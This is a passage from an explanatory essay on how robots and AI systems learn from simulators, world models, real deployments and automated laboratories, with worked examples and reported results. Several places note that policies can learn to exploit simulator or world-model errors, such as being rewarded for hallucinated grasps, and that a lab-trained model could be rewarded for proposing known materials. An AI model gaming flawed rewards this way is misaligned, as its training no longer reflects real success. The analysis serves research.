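These figures are less conclusive than they look. *DREAM* ranked its policies correctly on both tasks, but a random ranking of three policies is correct one time in six. *MolmoSpaces* had 752 real attempts at picking but fewer at opening and closing things, where the correlations were positive but less certain. *X2Real* had the most trouble with tasks that required precision. One policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation.

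Simulation was harder than reality in that case, as it mostly was in *DREAM*, where simulated success was usually 7 to 14 points too low. The *X2Real* policy had trained without any simulated data, so the simulator was the unfamiliar environment. Vedder's proposal needs policies to transfer from simulation to reality. Training is also a more demanding test of a simulator than evaluation is, because a policy can learn to rely on the simulator's errors only if it trains there.

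### Turning real scenes into simulations

Building an accurate simulation by hand takes a lot of work for each new task. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R)* (2026) describes a system that starts from the real task. World Labs, led by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, got the technology when it acquired the robotics start-up SceniX in July.

The team first records the robot, its cameras, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. It reconstructs these as an interactive simulation, using different modelling techniques for different objects. To check the result, it plays the same sequence of movements in the simulation and on the real robot and compares what happens. It then creates thousands of variations by changing the lighting, clutter, physics, camera angle and position of the objects. The team trains a policy on these variations, runs it on the real robot, and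 uses its failures to guide which variations to generate next.

World Labs says its policies used no real-world training data, though the reconstruction used recordings of the real task. The real robots worked for an hour without human help in five tasks, including routing a power cord around a refrigerator, plugging and unplugging cables, and moving test tubes. The cable tasks go well beyond picking and placing because cables are soft and plugging them in requires sustained contact. World Labs reports no failures in these runs but does not say how many attempts the robots made, so the results are hard to compare with those of Choi and colleagues.

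For a task in which one robot arm hands a cube to the other, researchers ran each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on hardware. Policies that did better in simulation also did better on hardware. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 trials and about 1.1 with 2,000, so simulation can detect improvements that are too small for a typical hardware test to detect. This only helps if the simulator's own error is smaller than the improvement.

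AI may also take over some of the work of building simulators. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses work by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and their collaborators in which coding agents set up simulations and write the reward functions, without demonstrations. If a robot arm keeps failing to drop a syringe into a disposal box, an agent can change the box or rewrite the reward. O'Shei objects that this replaces a data shortage with an evaluation problem, because the policy learns the assumptions about friction and sensors built into the agent's code, and only tests on real hardware can show whether those assumptions are right.

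### Practising inside predicted video

A world model is a simulator that has learned from recordings how scenes change. Many are video generators that also take the robot's movements as input. The policy receives an image and chooses a movement, the world model generates the next few frames, and the policy uses those to choose again. The resulting video then needs a score, which *World-Gymnast* (2026) gets from a vision-language model. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the world model itself predicts whether the attempt succeeded.

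A world model could in principle cover everything that appears in its training videos, because nobody has to write equations for an object such as a towel or measure its stiffness. However, the reward is no longer exact, because a learned model again assigns the score, and the events it scores are also predictions.

This kind of practice can still improve real robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), RL with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real-world tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The gains ranged from 5 points on a task the robot had almost mastered to 50 points on one involving a cup. *World-VLA-Loop* reports improvements of 36.7% and 26.6% on two real-world tasks after two rounds. After each round, the team retrained the world model on the new policy's attempts.

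In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also used real attempts to correct the world model before generating more practice from it. Their policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, of which the generated attempts contributed 11.6. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from real experience, but the generated attempts were still a useful addition and needed no robot.

World models can also rank policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies in predicted video and got a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robots. The comparison took 100 GPU-hours, or about four days on one GPU. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real performance on tasks that included routing a rope and sweeping up piles, which are hard to simulate with a physics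 engine. The paper recommends using the simulator to pick out promising policies when the differences between them are large.

A world model can produce a good ranking even when some of its individual predictions are wrong. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven world models the first image from a real recording and the robot's exact movements, then compared the predicted video with what had happened. Each episode lasted about two minutes, and around 40% of the actions in it failed. In one, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the predicted video showed the robot picking it up.

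O'Shei (2026), in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, reports that Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the robot's arm but only 45.4 for the object it was handling. O'Shei blames the training data, which consists mostly of successful demonstrations, so objects nearly always move when a gripper closes around them. Guo and colleagues make the same diagnosis, and the data for *World-VLA-Loop* deliberately includes attempts that nearly succeeded.

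Showing a successful grasp when the real one would have missed is especially harmful in training, because the policy can be rewarded for missing. The error also carries forward, since the model generates later frames from its own mistaken ones. If a model predicts each interaction correctly 95% of the time and never recovers from an error, its chance of still being right after ten interactions is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

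Measured visual accuracy fell steeply for some models. Cosmos 3 scored 53.99 over the first 30 seconds and 26.60 over complete episodes. GE-Sim 2.0 fell only from 73.86 to 63.33, so a steep decline is not inevitable. Short tasks limit the decline, and errors that help all policies equally may not change their ranking. But the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls for tests of whether policies learn to exploit a world model's errors, which we can't determine by ranking finished policies.

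Computation is another obstacle. Paxton notes that the most powerful world models often require too much of it to be used for every step of RL. Paxton discusses a method in which a large model generates the attempts and a small one approximates how changes in the robot's actions would affect them.

### Simulated software and "dreaming"

Computer-use agents practise on cloned websites, which are also simulators. These clones avoid the physics problem because the original sites are software too, but they can leave out much of what makes the real work difficult, such as old data, vague requests and other people.

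Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar system built by the company Turing, shows how much the wording of a request alone can affect an agent's success. Agents have to schedule meetings with only a limited view of other users' calendars. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, they succeeded about 90% of the time when a task gave the exact identifier of each calendar, and about 40% when it described the same calendars in ordinary language. A simulator that gave agents only precise instructions would therefore represent the job poorly, even if it copied the software faithfully. A language model can play the user and make vaguer requests, but how well the simulation matches the job then depends on how closely the model resembles real users.

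Dwarkesh Patel suggests that AI systems could eventually build such practice environments for themselves, and calls this "dreaming". After working for a particular user, a model would use a lot of compute to simulate that user's work, try different approaches in the simulation, and update its weights based on what succeeded. This would turn a small amount of real experience into a much larger amount of practice.

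Patel cites the precedent of EfficientZero, a system that learns a model of the game it plays. It would probably beat a person at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had two hours of practice, because it simulates dozens of games for every real step. Patel considers extending this to ordinary work much more speculative, since a game is far easier to simulate than the world. A model might practice on a copy of a company's software. To practice for a court case or a day of trading, it would also need to predict how judges or markets respond, and if it could already do that well, it would have much less left to learn.

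### Failures that nobody thought to simulate

Tobi Springenberg, also of Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a robot that folds cardboard boxes for chocolates. The robot worked well until a new shipment arrived with improperly cut flat sheets that stuck together, and it began picking up two at once. Springenberg points out that a neatly written simulator would supply one sheet at a time, so a robot trained only in simulation would never encounter the problem. The company therefore did all the RL for that project on real robots, although it also explores simulation as a research tool.

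A developer could add stuck sheets to the simulator and let the robot practise with thousands of variations. World Labs plans to use real failures in this way. But someone still has to discover the problem on a real production line first. Domain randomisation would be unlikely to produce it, because changing the friction of a single sheet never creates a second one.

Choi and colleagues warn that a team can train in only a few physical locations, which may turn a broadly capable policy into a specialist for those places. Training in a single scene had this effect in their simulations. Simulators can provide variety that would be far too expensive to build physically, but real deployments produce faults that nobody would have thought to simulate.

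## The view that robots and software agents must learn from real use

Some researchers think that many of the failures that keep AI systems from being useful, like the box-folding robot's trouble with stuck cardboard sheets, appear only in real use. They conclude that a deployed system should record its attempts, find out how each one ended and train on the results. If this works, every additional robot or user supplies training data.

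Robots especially need such data. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that a robot trained by imitation will sometimes make a small mistake, such as putting its gripper slightly in the wrong place. This puts the robot in a situation a little different from its training examples, where a bigger mistake is more likely, and the errors compound until the attempt fails. People who record demonstrations in advance can't easily cover these situations, because they don't know which mistakes the robot will make.

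### The general argument

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, made the general case for this view in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems are running out of high-quality human data to learn from, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They expect future systems to learn mostly from long streams of their own interaction with the world.

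Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an action. In RLHF, a person usually judges an answer without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it, so training can't favour an idea that would have turned out better than the rater expected. They call a reward "grounded" if it comes from the environment, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. A person can also supply a grounded reward, for instance by reporting that a cake tasted good. A user who wanted to get fitter would state that goal, and the system would learn which mix of measurements best reflected it.

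The essay is mostly a forecast. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof went well beyond its human examples, but its feedback came from an automatic checker, so the example supports the first of the four views at least as much as this one. Most of the evidence for learning from real use comes from robots.

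### How Recap learns from a robot's attempts

Physical Intelligence's method, Recap, combines demonstrations, corrections from a person who takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the robot's unaided attempts. The full paper, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), describes a loop that developers can repeat:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. Each attempt gets a label for success or failure, and a person may step in to correct mistakes.
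2. The developers train a value function, a model that estimates how well an attempt is going at any moment.
3. The software uses the value function to work out whether each short stretch of movement helped or hurt.
4. The policy trains on all the movements, good and bad, with an extra input that marks which are which.
5. In use, the robot always receives the "good" input.

The value function looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts how many steps the robot still needs. The prediction is a negative number, so higher is better and zero means the task is complete. For past successes, the software can simply count the steps that remained, while failures get an extra penalty. The advantage of a stretch of N steps is then

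advantage = rewards during the N steps + value afterwards − value before

Each step has a reward of −1. Say a robot is reaching for the portafilter, the handled filter holder of an espresso machine, and the value function predicts 600 more steps. Fifty steps later, the robot has a good grip and the value function predicts 500 more. The advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = +50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If it had gripped the portafilter at a bad angle and the value function now predicted 900 more steps, the advantage would be −350. The robot might not fail until it tried to insert the portafilter, but the grip correctly gets the low advantage.

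Many VLAs produce movements by gradually refining random noise, which makes it hard to calculate the probability of a given movement. Methods such as GRPO need that probability. Recap avoids the calculation by giving the policy the good-or-bad mark as an input and otherwise training it by ordinary imitation.

A simple example shows why this improves the policy. Suppose the robot held a handle near the end in 70% of past attempts and near the base in 30%, and the software marked 20% of the end grips and 80% of the base grips as good. Base grips then make up 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 63% of the good ones. A policy that has learned this pattern will hold the handle near the base 63% of the time when it gets the "good" input, up from 30%. As in RLHF, training reweights behaviour already in the data. New behaviour can come from the people who take over from the robot, and Recap marks all their corrections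 as good.

On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a new home, and assembled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates in a factory. The robot assembling boxes sometimes picked up several cardboard sheets that were stuck together, then put the extra ones back. Each of these long runs happened once, so they are better evidence of what the robots can do than of how often they succeed. The training also included human corrections, so the gains can't all be attributed to unaided practice.

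### Fifteen minutes of practice

Recap retrains the whole VLA, which takes a lot of data. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) describes a faster method for improving only the most delicate stage of a task. The VLA stays fixed during practice. An added component compresses the VLA's internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, called the RL token, and two small networks learn from it. One adjusts the movement the VLA proposes, and the other estimates how good the adjusted movement is. The networks are small enough for the robot's own computer to update them hundreds of times a second.

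*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026) tested this on driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure. The robots became up to three times faster at the hardest stage, and success on a difficult screw task rose from 20% to 65%. For the Ethernet cable, the median attempt took 66 control steps after training, compared with 228 for the original policy and 146 for people operating the robot remotely.

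The Ethernet training needed only 15 minutes of robot data but took two hours. Resets and other overhead took up the rest, so an even more efficient learning algorithm would have saved little time.

### One policy for a fleet

These methods tune the robot to one task at a time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four of the tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, and each typically took three to five minutes and had five to eight steps.

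The team began with 652.5 hours of existing data. About half were demonstrations, and the rest were attempts by older policies and recordings of people deliberately exploring ways to fail. After training on this data, the policy practised on the robots for four hours, which added about 60 robot-hours. People took over when a robot needed correction. In a separate timing run, an attempt typically reached the training software 41 seconds after it ended, and a new policy reached the robots 38 seconds after its release.

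| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Imitation plus human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Recap | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues, existing data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, with practice on the fleet | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The new practice raised the score on the long tasks from 0.79 to 0.91, although it added less than a tenth as much data as the team already had. The versions with human corrections and with Recap had at least as much new robot experience. However, Wang and colleagues built their own version of Recap for this comparison, and Recap's inventors might have got better results with it.

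The 95% average combines two kinds of score, so it is not a rate of completed tasks. Each attempt at a grocery task passed or failed, but on the long tasks human evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points and averaged them. A score of 0.91 on the long tasks could come from a robot that finishes nearly every task with an occasional retry, or from one that fails 9% of its steps outright. If those failures were independent, the second robot would fail at least one step in roughly 40 to 50% of its attempts.

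Extra experience also helped much less with a simpler learning method. Wang and colleagues' value function predicts a range of possible values for each situation. When they replaced it with a standard one that predicts a single number, practice on the fleet raised the long-task score only from 0.72 to 0.78. They think a single number doesn't distinguish between the successes, failures and human corrections that a fleet produces, and hides good results that are rare but repeatable.

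### From 16 robots to 96

In October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* extended the idea to a much larger fleet. In the last stage of training, its approach, Collective Experience Learning, gives the policy extra practice on the parts of successful attempts that resemble recent failures, without using human corrections. The researchers tested the final policies on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 trials per task. The policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2% of trials.

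Only one of the five tasks, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, used all 96 robots. The others used 16 or 32. On phone packing, success rose from 79.2% before this stage to 98.3% after it, but the result depended heavily on the size of the fleet:

| Robots used in training | Success at phone packing |
|---|---|
| Before this stage | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
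| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, training made the policy worse. The researchers suggest that small fleets had too few kinds of success to cover the ways the policy failed. Each robot practised for the same time in every run, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more attempts. The final improvement, from 64 robots to 96, was four more successes in 120 trials and could be partly luck.

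Choosing what to practise also mattered. With 16 robots, success fell from 86.7% to 64.2% when the policy copied all successful movements equally often and ignored the failures.

The robots had learned much of the task from people before this stage began. A policy that only imitated demonstrations packed the phone correctly in 2 of 120 trials. Further training on operators' corrections raised this to 95, and the robots started learning without them only after that.

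The researchers also tried the RL token method on the same task. A single robot reached 85.0% after about 40 complete attempts, with a person intervening roughly 40% of the time. Collective Experience Learning needed 16 robots to do about as well. Corrections from a skilled person seem to help far more per attempt than a success label, but a person can correct only a few robots at once. The fleet eventually did better because it could collect thousands of attempts without that help.

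### The work that people still do

Operators in the 96-robot run labelled every result and reset every scene, though they didn't drive the robots. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, so operators across the site had to lay out a phone, charger, cable, manual and case that often. Outside the lunch break, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving on average. Faults took up 1.3% of the fleet's 660 robot-hours, so most of the idle time must have gone to resets and other pauses.

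The robots also worked at a single site with operators on hand. A robot in someone's home would have nobody to prepare the next attempt, and its owner would have little patience for repeated failures. The study is therefore strong evidence that robots can learn from real attempts, but weaker evidence that they can learn while serving customers. Physical Intelligence's box-folding robot, which practised for a job in an actual factory, comes closer to doing that.

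Labelling is probably easier to automate than resetting, since models that judge video can already do some of it. Resetting requires a robot to undo its own work.

Xiao and colleagues automated both jobs in *ENPIRE*, published in June 2026. Before the robot practises, coding agents write a program that scores attempts, another that resets the scene, and limits that keep the robot's movements safe. People provide a few minutes of labelled successes and failures, state how fast and accurate the scorer must be, and give feedback on the results. These programs then stay fixed while the agents experiment with ways to train the robot.

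The reset programs can be elaborate. After the robot has seated a graphics card in a computer, the program finds the motherboard and slot in the camera images, grips the card, checks the force on the gripper, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. For tasks like this, the program sets up the next attempt just before the hardest step, so the robot spends little time practising what it can already do.

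With one robot station, the agents took more than 90 minutes to reach near-perfect success at putting pins into holes. With eight stations, each with its own coding agent, they took about 40 minutes. The agents shared code and borrowed one another's best ideas, but they spent more time reading each other's work, which left the robots idle for longer. Their total token use also grew faster than the number of stations.

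Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on tasks that include cutting a zip tie and organising pins in a box, but their measure allows eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded 44% of the time on each would reach 99% within eight. The researchers chose this measure to reward robots that notice a failure and recover, which is useful in practice. However, it makes the 99% figure hard to compare with the single-attempt results from the 96-robot fleet.

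ENPIRE removes most of the human work from each attempt, but people still have to help set up each new task. It is also best suited to tasks that a robot can undo. For example, a robot can pull out a pin and insert it again, but it needs a new orange each time it practices slicing one.

### Software that learns from its users

Software companies can collect feedback from real use far more easily. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company trains the model on these choices. Tab was then handling more than 400 million requests a day, about 40,000 times the number of attempts the 96 robots made in a day.

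The company's example gives an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance that the programmer accepts is p, then

expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training on this reward teaches the model when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

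This type of RL works best on data from the current model, so Cursor frequently releases new versions to its users. It took the company one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect enough data for the next update.

Code completion has nearly everything the robot studies lacked. Programmers label suggestions by accepting or ignoring them as they work, usually within seconds, and their next edit starts a new attempt without a reset. A bad suggestion does little harm because the programmer can ignore it. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, since people sometimes accept code with bugs. Chatbots trained on users' approval have a similar weakness.

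### Why one person's job is harder to learn

Cursor can combine all its users' choices because it uses them to train one model for one goal, making suggestions that programmers accept. A separate model for each user would have far less data to learn from.

If a programmer sees 500 suggestions a day and accepts 30% of them, telling a one-percentage-point improvement in that rate from chance would take about 16,800 suggestions from each version of the model (for a difference of two standard errors). The programmer would need more than a month to see that many from each version. All of Cursor's users together make that many requests in about four seconds.

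Most jobs provide much less feedback than code completion. An agent that closes a company's monthly accounts gets only 12 attempts a year. No keystroke shows whether the work was good, and some mistakes may be found only in an audit. The agent also can't redo the same month eight times to see which approach works best. A developer could combine the experience of agents at many companies, but each company has its own rules and preferences, and some would refuse to share their records.

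Getting enough feedback from each customer may be harder than storing what a model learns from it. The RL token method shows that a small network attached to a fixed model can learn a narrow skill from 15 minutes of data. But those 15 minutes included a few hundred tries at plugging in the same kind of cable, and a person marked the result of each one. An office assistant may get only a few corrections a week, each about a different task. Patel's idea of "dreaming", in which a model practises on simulations of its user's work, is meant to get more out of such limited experience.

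## The same view in science: learning from laboratory experiments

A robot can detect within seconds that a plug has missed its socket. Testing a prediction that a new compound will superconduct takes longer, because a chemist has to make a sample, cool it and measure its resistance. Several companies are building automated laboratories to speed up this kind of work. AI models propose the experiments, robots carry them out, and the measurements go back to the models.

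One of these companies is Periodic Labs, which launched publicly in 2025 with $300 million in funding. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and later ran post-training at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind. In *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports Fedus's argument that a reward model trained on people's choices between two answers is not sensitive to whether either answer is correct. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, but no formal system can show whether an alloy will crack at high temperature.

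Periodic wants experiments to supply the reward instead. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, the company calls this "a physical reward function" and describes nature as its RL environment. Its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), also stressed the value of failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. A model trained on chemistry journals learns mostly from reactions that worked, much as the video models in robotics were trained mostly on successful grasps.

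In *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence*, Lila Sciences' technology chief, Beam (2026), shares Silver and Sutton's concern about the shortage of human data and argues that experiments can provide new data indefinitely. Beam says Lila's platform has already produced trillions of tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for the whole internet. Lila's count includes written reasoning as well as data, so it doesn't show how much came from measurements.

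### From proposal to measurement

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have published an unusually detailed account of such a laboratory at work. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, looked for a cheaper way to make a green fluorescent protein without living cells. The reaction combines DNA that encodes the protein, lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria) and a long list of salts, sugars and other chemicals. The loop had four stages:

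1. GPT-5 proposed a plate of 78 recipes. A program checked that the laboratory had the ingredients and that the volumes would fit.
2. Robots mixed four copies of each recipe, in drops of 20 millionths of a litre, and incubated them, usually for 20 hours.
3. An instrument measured how brightly each mixture glowed, which shows how much protein it contains.
4. GPT-5 received the results, analysed them, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next plates.

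Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures, and people prepared and loaded the materials. Only two of the 480 plates had basic design errors. In one of them, GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong, so the wells contained only glucose and ribose.

Over six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes, or roughly 200 a day. At the prices the researchers used, the ingredients cost about three cents per reaction, or about 13 cents for four copies of a recipe, not counting the plates, robots and staff. A plate took about a day, but GPT-5 received results in large batches, and even the last three rounds took about three weeks each.

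*Marginal Revolution* predicts quick feedback from laboratories that AI systems can run day and night, citing the game-playing system AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in nine hours. But AlphaZero could play a game almost instantly, while some laboratory experiments need time for samples to incubate. Laboratory robots also break down. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes automated laboratories, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, that work around the clock but still need students on call to repair them.

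### Choosing the next experiment

When each result takes a day, the choice of experiment matters more than it does in coding. The recipe with the highest predicted yield is often a poor choice, because it may closely resemble recipes that the laboratory has already tested. A common statistical method, Bayesian optimisation, also takes account of how uncertain each prediction is. One version calculates the expected improvement over the best result so far:

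expected improvement = (m − b) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (m − b) / s

Here m is the predicted yield, s is the uncertainty of the prediction (its standard deviation) and b is the best yield so far. Φ(z) is the probability that the recipe beats the best, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Suppose the best recipe so far yields 3.0 grams per litre, and the software is considering three others:

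| Recipe | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Chance of beating 3.0 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.1 | 0.1 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Y | 2.8 | 0.6 | 37% | 0.15 |
| Z | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.0004 |

The software picks Y because Y has a reasonable chance of being a large improvement, while X would almost certainly be a small one. It does so even though Y will probably be worse than the current best. If Y then yields only 2.6, the software lowers its predictions for similar recipes and tests X next. If Y cost twice as much to test as X, the order could change, because X would offer more expected improvement per dollar.

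When choosing a batch to test, the software also has to spread its choices out, because the 78 recipes with the highest expected improvement might all be near-copies of Y.

A language model can weigh these things less formally. Smith and colleagues let GPT-5 design its own recipes, and in the early rounds another language model, playing the head of the laboratory, scored the designs before the robots ran them. The scoring didn't clearly help. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without scoring, so judging a design on paper was apparently a weak substitute for running the experiment.

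### Six rounds of protein recipes

At first, copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 noted this in its notebook, and the staff changed several stock solutions, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. Averaging four copies then gives an error of about 8.5%. Even with this smaller error, if all 7,809 recipes in the last round had been equally good, chance alone would have made the best one look about 30% better than average.

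The researchers retested leading recipes in larger plates and in tubes. The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous published best of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Grams per litre in tubes | Grams per litre in the robots' small plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| 2 | $425 | 3.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
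| 4 | $446 | 2.92 | 0.49 |
| 5 | $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |
| 6 | $470 | 2.75 | 0.53 |
| Previous best | $698 | 2.39 | about 0.25 |

The two recipes that were cheapest in tubes made the least protein of the six in small plates, where the reactions get less oxygen. Some of the plate measurements are very uncertain, but the difference is a warning for anyone who wants to use experimental results as the reward. Although the robots measured real reactions, their results were a poor guide to which of the leading recipes would do best in a tube.

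It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the loop. Before the fourth round, the team switched to a different DNA design, improved the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access and a paper describing the previous best recipe. Performance then jumped, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the previous recipe's cost, and the new procedure used less of both in every reaction, so most of the saving per litre came from reducing amounts that GPT-5 apparently wasn't varying. However, its recipes did have to work with less of both, and they produced more protein.

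OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it optimised for only one protein in one system. Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known earlier automated laboratory is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and identified the products by how they scattered X-rays. It became famous in 2023 for making 41 new compounds in 17 days, according to BestHub, a technology site. The targets were crystals that calculations had predicted to be stable. If a recipe failed, the software used the result to suggest another.

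In 2024 a group that included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The calculations had assumed that each element has its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share positions at random. The resulting X-ray pattern can look much like the predicted one, and the A-Lab's software had accepted such patterns as matches.

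Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what a laboratory could do on its own. The robots made a lot of material quickly, but the weak point was working out what they had made.

This undermines one of the simpler arguments for automated laboratories. In *Investing in Periodic Labs*, the venture capital firm a16z writes that someone who predicts a material's properties and then makes it will know definitively whether the prediction was right. But an X-ray pattern still needs interpretation. A model trained on the A-Lab's conclusions could have earned rewards for proposing materials that chemists already knew.

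A new material also isn't necessarily useful. Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* reports that critics complain AI-suggested materials have shown little practical value beyond their predicted stability. Periodic hopes to address this by measuring properties that matter to industry.

### Measurements as training rewards

Like AlphaEvolve's scores, the protein measurements guided a search. The researchers did not report using them to update GPT-5's weights. Training on such measurements with RL might help a model make better first proposals on its next problem.

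Smith and colleagues think their laboratory produces enough data for RL. In its last three rounds, it tested about 250 recipes a day. At that rate, it would take almost three years to score 256,000 attempts, the number used in InstructGPT's RL run. But robots have learned narrow skills from a few hundred attempts, so a model might learn to optimise one kind of reaction much sooner. The delay may be the harder problem, because with a 20-hour incubation, a model that waited for fresh results before each update could improve only about once a day.

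Lila Sciences says it uses RL in both simulations and laboratory experiments, and it has run hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments, but there is still little published evidence of what the laboratory rewards add. Periodic's first model, Neon, released in September 2026, is a more concrete case of a model learning from a company's own laboratory. According to DeepTech深科技's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026), Periodic started from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and trained it further on its own laboratory data. Neon has about a trillion parameters and interprets X-ray patterns, the step where the A-Lab went wrong. It beat GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark. However, learning to interpret measurements is different from being rewarded when a proposed experiment succeeds.

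Some researchers in AI, where testing an idea often means training a model, have tried predicting the results of experiments instead of measuring them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected records of more than 2,600 experiments that had used over 171,000 GPU-hours, an average of about 66 each. They asked language models to predict how new experiments would turn out. Knowledge drawn from past results raised the rank correlation between the predictions and the real outcomes by 0.27.

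*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) goes further and uses such predictions as the reward in RL. Scoring a proposal then takes one call to a language model instead of a training run. The researchers had to rank repeated proposals below all valid ones, because a repeat could get a high predicted score without adding new information. Their method is a trained judge that can consult a record of real experiments, so it depends on how well old results predict the outcomes of new ideas.

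### AlphaFold and stored feedback

Slow feedback can still train a model quickly if somebody has saved enough of it. The best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, but biologists have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold on about 170,000 of these results, which would represent some 14,000 years of work if each had taken one person only a month. AlphaFold can now predict a shape in minutes, and in a 2020 competition many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

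The Protein Data Bank records protein shapes in a standard form, and a protein's basic shape doesn't depend much on which laboratory measured it. Laboratory records in most other fields are smaller and messier.

*Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) examines a more typical case, using recordings of xenobots, which are small clusters of frog cells that move by themselves. Scientists had made the recordings for other purposes, giving each xenobot an electrical pulse of varying length and recording its behaviour. The paper examines whether a model can use these recordings to turn written instructions into pulses. This first requires separating behaviour that the pulse affects from behaviour that is equally common regardless of the pulse. Otherwise, the model could learn to choose pulses for behaviour that would have happened anyway.

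A model trained on stored measurements can also be wrong about new cases. In 2024, Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with experimental data and found substantial errors in roughly 10% of the parts where its confidence was highest. The predictions are accurate enough to speed up a biologist's work considerably, but not to replace measurement when a drug has to fit a particular part of the protein.

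### Calculated stand-ins

When no large archive exists, researchers often calculate a substitute for the measurement. They usually estimate a crystal's energy with density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. The crystal is probably stable if its energy is low enough compared with that of competing materials.

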